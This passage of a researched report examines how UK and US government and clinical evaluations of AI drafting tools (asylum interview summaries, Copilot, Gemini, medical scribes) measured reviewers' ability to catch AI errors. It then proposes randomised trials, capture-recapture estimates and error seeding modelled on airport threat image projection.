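The department picked two offices for each pilot because they were available, and staff logged their own cases. The department left the six survey responses from the second phase out of its analysis. The 23-minute saving was a 32 percent reduction, which implies that caseworkers spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without a summary and 49 with one.

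### Why the pilot could not measure the catch rate

Technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did. They withdrew 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. This precaution was sensible because the claims were real, but it meant that few errors would have reached the decisions even if the caseworkers had checked nothing.

The 9 percent is also the share of summaries with at least one error, so a summary with six invented events would count the same as one with a single wrong date.

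The department scored a sample of decisions from each group to see whether the tool affected them. Similar shares passed, and no decision failed for a reason related to the tool. The Home Office does not give the sample size. Even if it had scored all 429 logged cases and about 60 percent had passed, a difference of up to 11 percentage points could have been due to chance. The faulty summaries would probably have changed the pass rate by less than that, even if the specialists had left them in. If half of them had each caused a decision to fail that would otherwise have passed, the pass rate would have fallen by 4.5 points.

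The scores may not be reliable. They came from the department's routine quality checks, recorded in a system called Calibre. John Tuckett (2026), the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, reports serious weaknesses in those checks in *An inspection of asylum casework*. Senior caseworkers are supposed to review the work of the specialists who assess decisions, but some offices were not doing so. Where they did, only 38 percent of the reviews concerning decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The share was even lower the previous year, when both phases of the summary pilot took place. These figures cover many offices, so the specialists who scored the pilot's decisions may have done better or worse.

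The department looked for overreliance by interviewing caseworkers, none of whom felt that a summary had influenced their decision. Interviews are a weak test of this, because a caseworker who accepts a false statement doesn't know that it is false.

Twenty-three percent of users said they were not fully confident in the summaries. That figure seems to come from the survey of 26 people, in which case it would be six caseworkers. Their doubts may have been useful if they led to more checking, but the department did not compare how they used the summaries with how confident caseworkers did.

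### One tool with references and one without

The interview summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left references out of the pilot to keep the tool technically simpler. Some caseworkers said they saved little time because they had to find the passages themselves. Only 42 percent of survey respondents felt that the summary gave them the right amount of information, although 77 percent said it helped them understand the case quickly.

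The policy search tool did give references. Users judged the information and references sufficient for 82 percent of their queries. Of the 39 survey respondents, 79 percent were confident that the answers accurately represented the policy notes, and two people were not. The evaluation mentions no specialist check of the answers, so it can't show whether this confidence was justified. Caseworkers also had to open the full policy document, but the evaluation doesn't report how often they did.

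These results don't show what references contributed, because the two tools did different jobs for different staff. Users' opinions also did not consistently favor either tool. In the surveys, 65 percent wanted to keep using the summary tool, which had no references, compared with 54 percent for the search tool.

### Checks after the tools went live

All asylum caseworkers could use the policy search tool from July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026. That April, an MP asked about the tools' error rates. The minister responsible, Alex Norris, repeated the pilot's figures of 9 percent and 23 percent in *Asylum* (2026).

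In another written answer eight days later, Norris said caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Regular quality checks cover whether they considered every supporting document. Specialists were testing the search tool, staff could report errors to a dedicated inbox, and the department was setting out the same approach for summaries. Norris also said the department logs the questions staff ask so that it can audit them.

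One of these safeguards, testing of the search tool, soon stopped. Norris's successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed this by August, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

Between April and July 2026, specialists checked 203 interview summaries. Of these, 139 passed and 45 (22 percent) failed, according to Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. The 56 summaries that failed or that someone flagged went to a second review, where 30 failed, about 15 percent of the original sample.

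The error rates are higher than in the pilot, as Open Rights Group points out, but the specialists seem to have applied a different standard. The department told a member of the public that a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for consistency. The form also scores relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth notes that a summary can't fail because of a low relevance score.

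In the pilot, missing information was a reason to withdraw a summary. The new standard could therefore pass some summaries that the old one would have rejected, but it could also fail an accurate summary for being unhelpful. The figures don't show whether the tool got worse.

The bigger change is that specialists read every summary first in the pilot but checked only about 0.3 percent after the roll-out. That percentage is based on Open Rights Group's estimate of 70,000 cases over the four months, as the department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. If there was one summary for each case and 15 percent were unfit for use, caseworkers received more than 10,000 unfit summaries. According to Illingworth, the inbox for reporting problems got seven messages in four months.

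Caseworkers may have noticed more bad summaries than the seven they reported. Reporting an error takes time, and a caseworker who spots one can ignore the summary and use the transcript instead. Reports to the inbox therefore don't measure the catch rate any better than the pilot did.

### Do caseworkers compare the summary with the transcript?

Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers have no duty to check the AI's output against its source, so the quality of oversight depends on the individual. Alsherif works for Open Rights Group. Ministers reply that caseworkers have to read all the evidence. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker can read a transcript and a summary without comparing them line by line. A quality check on whether they considered every document won't reveal an error they copied from the summary.

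Illingworth sees a conflict between that rule and the time saved. Caseworkers saved the 23 minutes when reviewing the transcript, so in his view the tool saves time only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript. But caseworkers may also read the whole transcript faster if they already know the outline, and the department meant the summary partly to help them refamiliarise themselves with a case. The pilot recorded how long people took but not how much they read, so it can't show whether they read faster or read less.

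Staff under pressure are more likely to skim. Of the 262 caseworkers who answered the inspector's survey, 84 percent believed that senior managers put quantity ahead of quality. The department raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when none of its main offices was meeting quality targets.

Asylum claimants are best placed to catch errors in the AI summaries of their interviews, because they know what they said, as a patient knows what they told a doctor. But they don't see the summaries, and the Home Office does not tell them specifically that it has used AI in their case. *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which Open Rights Group commissioned, argues that claimants have a right to know and to receive the summary. In a passage that the Electronic Immigration Network quotes, the opinion describes the asylum seeker as "well-placed to correct" it. Claimants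 could also notice omissions. According to its contents list, the opinion also criticises the lack of an adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions.

Open Rights Group also questions the time savings. It calculated that average monthly initial decisions had fallen by about 42 percent since April 2026, compared with the same period in 2025. This doesn't show that the tools slowed anyone down, because there may have been fewer claims to decide. The inspector reports that the backlog had already dropped below 50,000 cases by November 2025.

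In October 2026, a Home Office spokesperson said that the department regularly monitors the asylum tools and has promised to publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspector's office had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for the next year. The office had already found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one tool varied.

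### Why 22 percent is not a hallucination rate

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) covers a trial of Microsoft's assistant for Word, Outlook and other office programs. The department had 1,000 licences for October to December 2024. About 70 percent went to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. During one week in November, the department asked licence holders to keep a diary of each task they used Copilot for. It analysed 300 diaries (a 32 percent response rate), which described 1,424 tasks.

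The diary also included a question on whether people had come across "false or misleading information presented as fact" at any time in the pilot. Twenty-two percent had, 43 percent had not and 11 percent were unsure. Another 22 percent did not answer, and 3 percent had not used the tool.

These figures are shares of people, so they don't show how often Copilot made things up. They also depend on how well people check its output. A user who accepts an invented statement will answer "no", so a department with careless staff could report fewer hallucinations than one with careful staff and the same tool.

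A simple model shows how much the figure leaves open. Let h be the share of outputs that contain a hallucination, d the chance that the user notices it and n the number of outputs each person gets. Then:

share of users who report a hallucination = 1 − (1 − h × d)ⁿ

Users took an average of 72 Copilot actions during the pilot. If everyone had taken exactly 72, a result of 22 percent would mean that h × d was about 0.35 percent. That could happen if 0.7 percent of outputs contained a hallucination and users noticed half of them, or if 3.5 percent did and users noticed one in ten. Users would have missed nine times as many hallucinations in the second case.

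For 51 percent of emails and 48 percent of meeting summaries, people said they spent less time on quality assurance with Copilot than without it. They may have had less to correct, or they may have checked less carefully. Some interviewees admitted that they might not review an output thoroughly if they weren't going to share it.

The department also ran a more direct test, in which it watched six people with Copilot and five without it do short tasks, such as summarising information and drafting a report. An analyst scored the results for accuracy and quality without knowing who had used the tool. According to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*, people with Copilot produced better report summaries in less time, but quality and accuracy varied a good deal between tasks.

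Unlike most official evaluations, this test scored the finished work. But with 11 people spread over four kinds of task, one careless participant could change the result, and the department advises caution. The analyst scored whether the answers were correct overall rather than counting the false statements that people left in.

### Other assistants in government

The department's trial was part of a larger experiment in which 20,000 UK civil servants received Copilot. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or more than two hours over a five-day week (Werner, 2025, *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*). But in the latest survey of the whole civil service, only about 26 percent of staff said that AI saved them more than an hour a week (Bowie, 2026, *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*). The two findings are compatible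 because the survey included people who had no Copilot licence or hardly used AI, and estimates of time saved depend heavily on whom an organisation asks.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which provides buildings and technology to other federal agencies, gave about 250 employees access to Google's Gemini for 90 days from October 2024. Halfway through, evaluators interviewed ten of the 13 most frequent users. GSA's *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence users needs* reports that the interviewees knew output could be inaccurate or incomplete and stressed that human review was important. How they checked output depended on the task and their experience. The evaluators recommended helping staff develop rules of thumb for checking accuracy.

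Even the keen users interviewed had no common way of checking. Nobody counted errors, so the interviews don't show which way worked best. Heavy users may also have had better experiences than average, because employees who gave up on Gemini after finding mistakes would not have been among the top 13.

Probation officers in England and Wales use Justice Transcribe, a tool the Ministry of Justice developed to replace manual notes of meetings. According to Bowie, it summarised more than 150,000 meetings and saved over 25,000 hours between October 2025 and February 2026. That is about ten minutes a meeting. The article gives no accuracy figure.

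An officer who doesn't have to take notes can pay more attention to the person in the room, but then has no notes to compare with the summary. The officer must check it from memory or against whatever transcript or recording the service keeps. Five minutes of checking would use up half of the average time saved.

### Clinical notes before and after editing

Researchers can learn more about checking from hospitals that keep the recording of a consultation, the scribe's draft and the note that the clinician signed. Comparing the draft with the signed note shows every change. To find out which changes were corrections, and which errors nobody touched, someone has to compare both versions with the recording:

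errors in the signed note = errors in the draft − errors corrected + errors added

Suppose a draft has ten errors and the clinician makes 40 changes. Six correct an error, one introduces a new error and 33 only alter the style. The signed note has five errors, four missed and one new, and the catch rate is 60 percent. Comparing only the draft and the signed note would show the 40 changes, and a careful reader might recognise the six corrections, but the comparison could not reveal the four errors the clinician missed.

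Measuring draft quality by edits can reverse the result. If a clinician signs every draft without reading it, there are no edits, and the software would appear to have made no mistakes.

Fox and colleagues' audit of three commercial AI scribes found failures in 31.3 percent of draft notes, but it did not cover the notes clinicians signed. If each faulty draft had one failure and clinicians caught a third of them, as doctors did in the patient-message simulation, about 21 percent of signed notes would still be faulty. If clinicians caught 90 percent, about 3 percent would be.

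A third of failures may be too pessimistic an estimate for notes, because a clinician who has just seen the patient can remember the conversation, while the doctors in the simulation were handling messages from patients they had never met. It may also be too optimistic, because a clinician at the end of a long day may sign a dozen notes at once. An audit of the drafts can't show which is the case.

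### What each evaluation measured

In the table, a dash means that the published account cited above gives no figure.

| Evaluation | Time | Satisfaction | Confidence | Errors in drafts | Errors in final documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office summaries, pilot | 23 minutes saved per case | 65% would keep using it | 23% not fully confident | 9% of summaries withdrawn | Not counted, but a sample of decisions scored |
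| Home Office policy search, pilot | 37 minutes saved per case | 54% would keep using it | 79% confident in accuracy | – | Not counted, but a sample of decisions scored |
| Home Office summaries after roll-out | – | – | – | 22% of 203 failed the first check | – |
| Department for Business and Trade, Copilot | Small savings on most tasks | 72% satisfied | Discussed in interviews | 22% of respondents recalled a hallucination | Accuracy scores for 11 people's test tasks |
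| GSA, Gemini | – | Discussed in interviews | Discussed in interviews | – | – |
| Justice Transcribe | Over 25,000 hours saved | – | – | – | – |
| Audit of three medical scribes | – | – | – | Verified failure in 31.3% of notes | – |

The last column has no count of errors in documents that staff had reviewed and signed. The Colorado benefits trial and the police-report studies did not count these errors either. They relied on reviewers' judgements of quality.

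None of the evaluations in the table switched one detection feature on for some staff and off for others. The Home Office and the Department for Business and Trade compared people who had a tool with people who had none, so their results combine the effect of the drafts with the effect of any features for checking them.

The MIT and Accenture experiment came closer, because it varied only the highlights and counted the errors people missed. But its participants were writing summaries for a study, not documents their employer would send out under their names.

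## How could an organisation find out whether a feature reduces uncaught errors?

An organisation can give the feature to some reviewers at random, withhold it from others, and count the errors left in both groups' finished documents. Counting takes a lot of work because someone has to compare each document with its sources. Planting known errors in drafts reduces this work, but the results can be misleading if the planted errors are easier to notice than real ones.

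### A trial, step by step

1. Choose the main measure (here, the share of errors that reviewers miss) and the number of drafts in advance. Publishing the plan stops the organisation from later picking whichever measure looks best.
2. Save every first draft, its sources and the final version. Draft One did not keep first drafts, so an organisation may need to ask its supplier for this.
3. Assign the feature at random. Both groups should use the same drafting model on the same kinds of document.
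4. Have independent checkers compare each first draft with its sources and mark every error.
5. Have the checkers look for each error in the final version, without knowing which group it came from. They should also mark errors the reviewer added and correct text the reviewer removed.
6. Compare the groups' missed errors, time spent and correct text removed. Include reviewers who had the feature but ignored it, because some staff will ignore it in daily work too.

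Without a count of correct text removed, a reviewer who deleted every doubtful sentence would get a perfect score.

The organisation can randomly assign the feature to drafts or to reviewers. If it randomises drafts, each reviewer works both with and without the feature, so the most careful reviewers can't all end up in one group. But a reviewer who gets used to highlights may start skimming drafts that have none. Randomising reviewers avoids this problem but requires more of them.

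To test two features, an organisation needs four groups, because comparing staff who have both features with staff who have neither wouldn't show which feature helped. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses reviewed past intensive-care cases. They worked with no AI, with a prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with annotations on the patient's data, or with both. An office could test source links and highlights the same way.

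The organisation should also tell every group of reviewers the same thing about who wrote the draft. In a preregistered experiment described in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or AI. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that more than 1,300 teachers took part. They were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they believed AI had given it. Because only the label differed, this is more direct evidence of automation bias than the doctors' simulation.

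### Errors that the checkers miss

The checkers will overlook some errors too. If two of them work separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many errors there are in total:

total errors ≈ errors found by the first × errors found by the second / errors found by both

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, gives an example with two people looking for errors in a program. One finds 20, the other finds 25, and six are on both lists. The second person found six of the first person's 20 errors, or 30 percent, so the second person's 25 errors are probably about 30 percent of all the errors in the program, or about 83 in total. Together they found 39 different errors, so about 44 would remain.

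The true total in the example is 100, and the estimate differs only because of chance. In practice, the estimate will also tend to be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find. For instance, if neither checker looks up references, invented ones won't affect the estimate. Checkers therefore need written instructions that include searching a catalogue for every reference.

An office might use a language model as one of the checkers. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) advises against telling the model how many errors to expect. When the prompt gave GPT-5.4 the correct number, the model's score for counting errors rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the right ones stayed at 0.20. An office that checked only the totals would have greatly overestimated how well the model found errors.

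### Why user reports and edit counts are not enough

Users can't report an error they haven't noticed, and their opinion of a tool may change little even when they see many more errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment with 577 US adults. Each person saw an AI tool make ten diagrams and learned that one, three or five of them were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn $0.50 if it made the right diagram.

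The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Five times as many errors reduced the average bid by only 22 percent, even though participants had seen a summary of the tool's mistakes. Participants did not have to correct the diagrams, so the experiment did not measure what share of errors they would catch.

Edit counts combine corrections with changes of style, and only the checkers' list of errors can show which edits were corrections.

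### Counting flagged and unflagged errors separately

In the dictation experiment, underlining helped people catch the errors it marked but seemed to make them miss more of the others. A trial that reports only the overall share of missed errors could therefore show no difference even if highlights had large but opposite effects on marked and unmarked errors.

The organisation can measure the two effects by running the detector on every draft but hiding its flags from the group without the feature. It can then compare how often the two groups miss errors, separately for those the detector flagged and those it didn't. If the two effects cancel out, the overall figure would show no benefit, even though a better detector could make the feature worthwhile.

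### How many drafts a trial needs

Suppose an organisation wants to detect a fall in the share of errors missed from 30 to 20 percent. It might accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real (a power of 80 percent). If a and b are the two shares and m is their average, a standard formula gives:

errors per group = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

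The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With a = 0.30, b = 0.20 and m = 0.25, the trial needs about 293 errors in each group. If one draft in ten contains a single error, each group needs about 2,930 drafts.

A trial needs fewer drafts if they contain more errors. The audit of medical scribes found a failure in 31.3 percent of notes. At that rate, about 940 notes per group would contain 293 errors, assuming one error in each faulty note. Detecting a smaller effect takes many more errors. In the dictation experiment, underlining reduced the share of errors missed from 19 to 16 percent, and a trial would need about 2,500 errors per group to detect a reduction that small.

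The formula also assumes that each error gives independent information. But each reviewer handles many drafts, and a careful reviewer will catch most of the errors in them while a careless one misses most. If the organisation randomises people, it must multiply the sample by:

1 + (k − 1) × ρ

Here k is the number of errors each reviewer encounters, and ρ measures how similar one reviewer's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different reviewers' results) to 1 (all the same). With k = 10 and ρ = 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, so each group needs 425 errors, which requires 4,250 drafts and 43 reviewers. At 15 minutes per draft, checking both groups' drafts would take 2,125 hours, more than a year of one person's work.

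Counting unflagged errors separately requires a larger sample. Detecting a rise from 30 to 40 percent in the share of unflagged errors that reviewers miss would take about 356 unflagged errors per group. If the detector flags 40 percent of errors, each group needs about 593 errors in total, twice the original number, before allowing for differences between reviewers.

### Estimating missed errors from seeded ones

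Seeded errors reduce this work because the organisation already knows where they are. The share of them that the reviewer finds serves as an estimate of the share of genuine errors found:

genuine errors ≈ genuine errors found × seeded errors planted / seeded errors found

If a reviewer finds 7 of 10 seeded errors and 14 genuine ones, the document contained an estimated 14 × 10 / 7 = 20 genuine errors, six of them still uncaught.

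According to the 1977 report, H. D. Mills suggested this method for computer programs. The method adapts a way of counting wild animals, in which biologists tag some fish, release them and see what share of the next catch has tags.

Ten seeded errors give only a rough estimate. The estimate of genuine errors remaining would have been about nine if the reviewer had found six of the seeded errors, and between three and four if the reviewer had found eight. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for a catch rate based on 7 out of 10 runs from about 40 to 89 percent, which puts the number of genuine errors remaining anywhere from about two to 21.

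Seeding more errors won't correct the estimate if seeded errors are easier to notice than genuine ones. If the reviewer catches 70 percent of seeded errors but only 35 percent of genuine ones, the 14 genuine errors found are 35 percent of 40, so 26 remain, not the estimated six. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter on software, calls the method's assumptions "troubling" but its estimate better than "a seat-of-the-pants guess".

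Separate estimates for each type of error can reduce the bias. An office could plant contradictions, omissions and invented references and calculate a catch rate for each. If the reviewer finds none of ten invented references, the formula can't give an estimate for that type because it would divide by zero, but the result still suggests that the reviewer isn't looking references up.

Seeded errors can also replace genuine ones in a trial. With one in each draft, 293 drafts per group would be enough before allowing for differences between reviewers. It doesn't matter if the seeded errors are easier to catch than genuine ones, as long as the feature helps equally with both. But a detector trained on errors that a program inserted may reliably flag similar seeded errors and miss subtler genuine ones, in which case the trial would exaggerate its benefit.

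An error in every draft would also make reviewers more alert than they are in daily work. An organisation could plant errors in only one draft in ten, but the trial would then need to be larger. It could also give different groups different error rates, as Anthis and colleagues did, to measure how the catch rate changes as errors become rarer. For drafting tools, some of these rates should be well below 10 percent.

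### What airports have learned from false threat images

Airports have used a similar method for years. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. Security screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows them whether the threat was fake. Schwaninger and Wales note that the basic principle is older than airport screening, citing a 1964 discussion of people who monitor radar.

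*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of results, from 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 2.9 percent of bags contained one.

They first asked how many false threats it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups or for a first indication. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images per screener.

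An office that seeded errors in 2.9 percent of drafts would need one reviewer to check about 3,450 drafts to collect 100 results. Seeded errors are therefore more practical for comparing groups than for judging individuals, because an office can pool the results of a group.

The number of images needed rose to 189 by the last six months, because most screeners scored so high that their scores hardly differed. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90 percent. An office that kept reusing the same planted sentences would probably have the same problem.

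The researchers also compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the false threats had almost 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found 79 percent of the real items, a lower rate than for the false threats. The scores were therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats got through.

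Some of the false images look artificial, for example because a bomb lies at a different angle from everything around it. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 600 images on 83 screeners. It estimates that without this kind of flaw, the share of threats missed would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. Where the system placed the threat mattered more, as leaving out images of simple bags lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points.

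Even if a planted error sounds natural, reviewers might find it easily in a three-line email but miss it in a dense report. An office should therefore plant errors in the kinds of document and passage where real ones occur.

Both studies support using false threat images to measure detection. Airports also use the images to help screeners find more real threats, but neither study had a group that worked without them, so the studies don't show whether they do. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who encounter threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no such image. They recommend continuing the covert tests.

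### How to plant realistic errors

An office can plant errors in test documents, modelled on mistakes its own tool has made. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) does something similar for financial documents. Experts list errors they have seen in real documents, software divides each document into self-contained passages, and a language model writes an error to fit the passage. Contracts get conflicting clauses and wrong legal references, while research reports get wrong dates, calculations and units. For calculation errors, the software chooses paragraphs with more than three numbers.

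In a fair test, reviewers must be able to find the error from the material they have. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) plants contradictions by changing a statement in one place and leaving the correct version elsewhere. In one example, the opening of a research paper claims a "2.5× speed-up" while the results still give 2.25×. The study used 145 errors, and its statistical analysis accounted for results for the same error tending to be alike. An office that showed every reviewer the same ten errors would learn mostly about those ten, however many people took part.

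The errors also need to vary in difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) plants errors in scientific papers, ranging from subtle to blatant, and almost every AI system it tested found more of the blatant ones. An average over all the errors would therefore depend on how many of each kind the researchers planted.

Someone should read the planted errors before the trial to check that they fit the surrounding text. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people judged 50 contradictions that a language model had written into research papers. They found that 34 percent did not fit the neighbouring sentences, although only 8 percent sounded obviously AI-generated. A reviewer could notice a poorly fitting error without checking any facts.

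These four studies planted errors to test software, but the same methods work for testing people. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked values that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse-gas emissions. The researchers varied whether the first three tables were all correct or all contained errors, and whether anyone who rejected a value also had to enter the right one. An office could use the same design to find out whether seeing several accurate drafts in a row makes reviewers careless, and whether reviewers let errors pass because correcting them takes effort.

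Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had experienced police officers correct prewritten reports containing planted hallucinations, omissions and events in the wrong order, according to the Federation of American Scientists' memo *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. The officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect had been holding a knife. The memo gives no catch rates, and the officers had no training in editing AI-generated text, so the exercise is more useful as a model for a trial than as a measure of how well police catch errors.

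### Seeding live records

A seeded error that a reviewer misses can end up in a real document. In a worked example from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 seeded faults in a program and 219 of an estimated 300 original ones. An estimated 108 faults remain, including 27 seeded ones.

A seeded error in a medical note could lead to a wrong dose. In a police report, it could implicate an innocent person and harm the officer who signed. It could cause the same trouble as the error in an AI-assisted report from King County, Washington, which mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. In a memo about that report, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, prosecutors warned that an officer who testifies that such a report is accurate "will be proven wrong".

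The safest option is to use copies of closed cases and keep the results out of the official files, so that nobody outside the office is at risk. Reviewers may be more careful in an exercise, but this would apply to both groups in a trial. If an organisation plants errors in live drafts, it should avoid urgent documents and facts that could cause serious harm if wrong, such as drug doses and criminal allegations. It should also tell staff in advance that some drafts contain planted errors, without saying which. The airport's screeners knew that the system was monitoring them.

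Removal has to happen before anyone signs:

1. The software stores a clean draft and a record of every seeded error.
2. When the reviewer finishes, the software records the result and reveals the seeded errors, including the ones the reviewer found.
3. The reviewer restores the correct text and reads the passage again. Airports do much the same, because a screener who finds a false threat has to inspect the bag again without it.
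4. A second person compares the document with the record and releases it for signing.

Software alone can't reliably tell whether an error remains in the finished letter. If a reviewer moves a false date into another sentence or rewrites "three weeks" as "21 days", a search for the original wording will miss the error. It will also miss any deadline elsewhere in the letter that the reviewer worked out from the false date.

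The organisation should keep the seeded draft separate from the clean one and label it clearly. This matters especially for police in California, who have to keep the AI's first draft. Without a label, a defence lawyer or auditor could mistake a planted statement for one the drafting tool invented.

European Union aviation rules require additional training for screeners who score below a set threshold in tests with false threats. There seems to be no comparable guidance for people who review AI drafts. The Federation of American Scientists wants the US National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, to study how police departments can monitor the quality of finished reports. It suggests regularly comparing reports with video, which police in Boulder, Colorado, have tried, and seeding drafts with errors like those AI tends to make. A few officers who repeatedly leave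 seeded errors in may need training, but if many officers do so, the problem is probably the tool or the way the department uses it.
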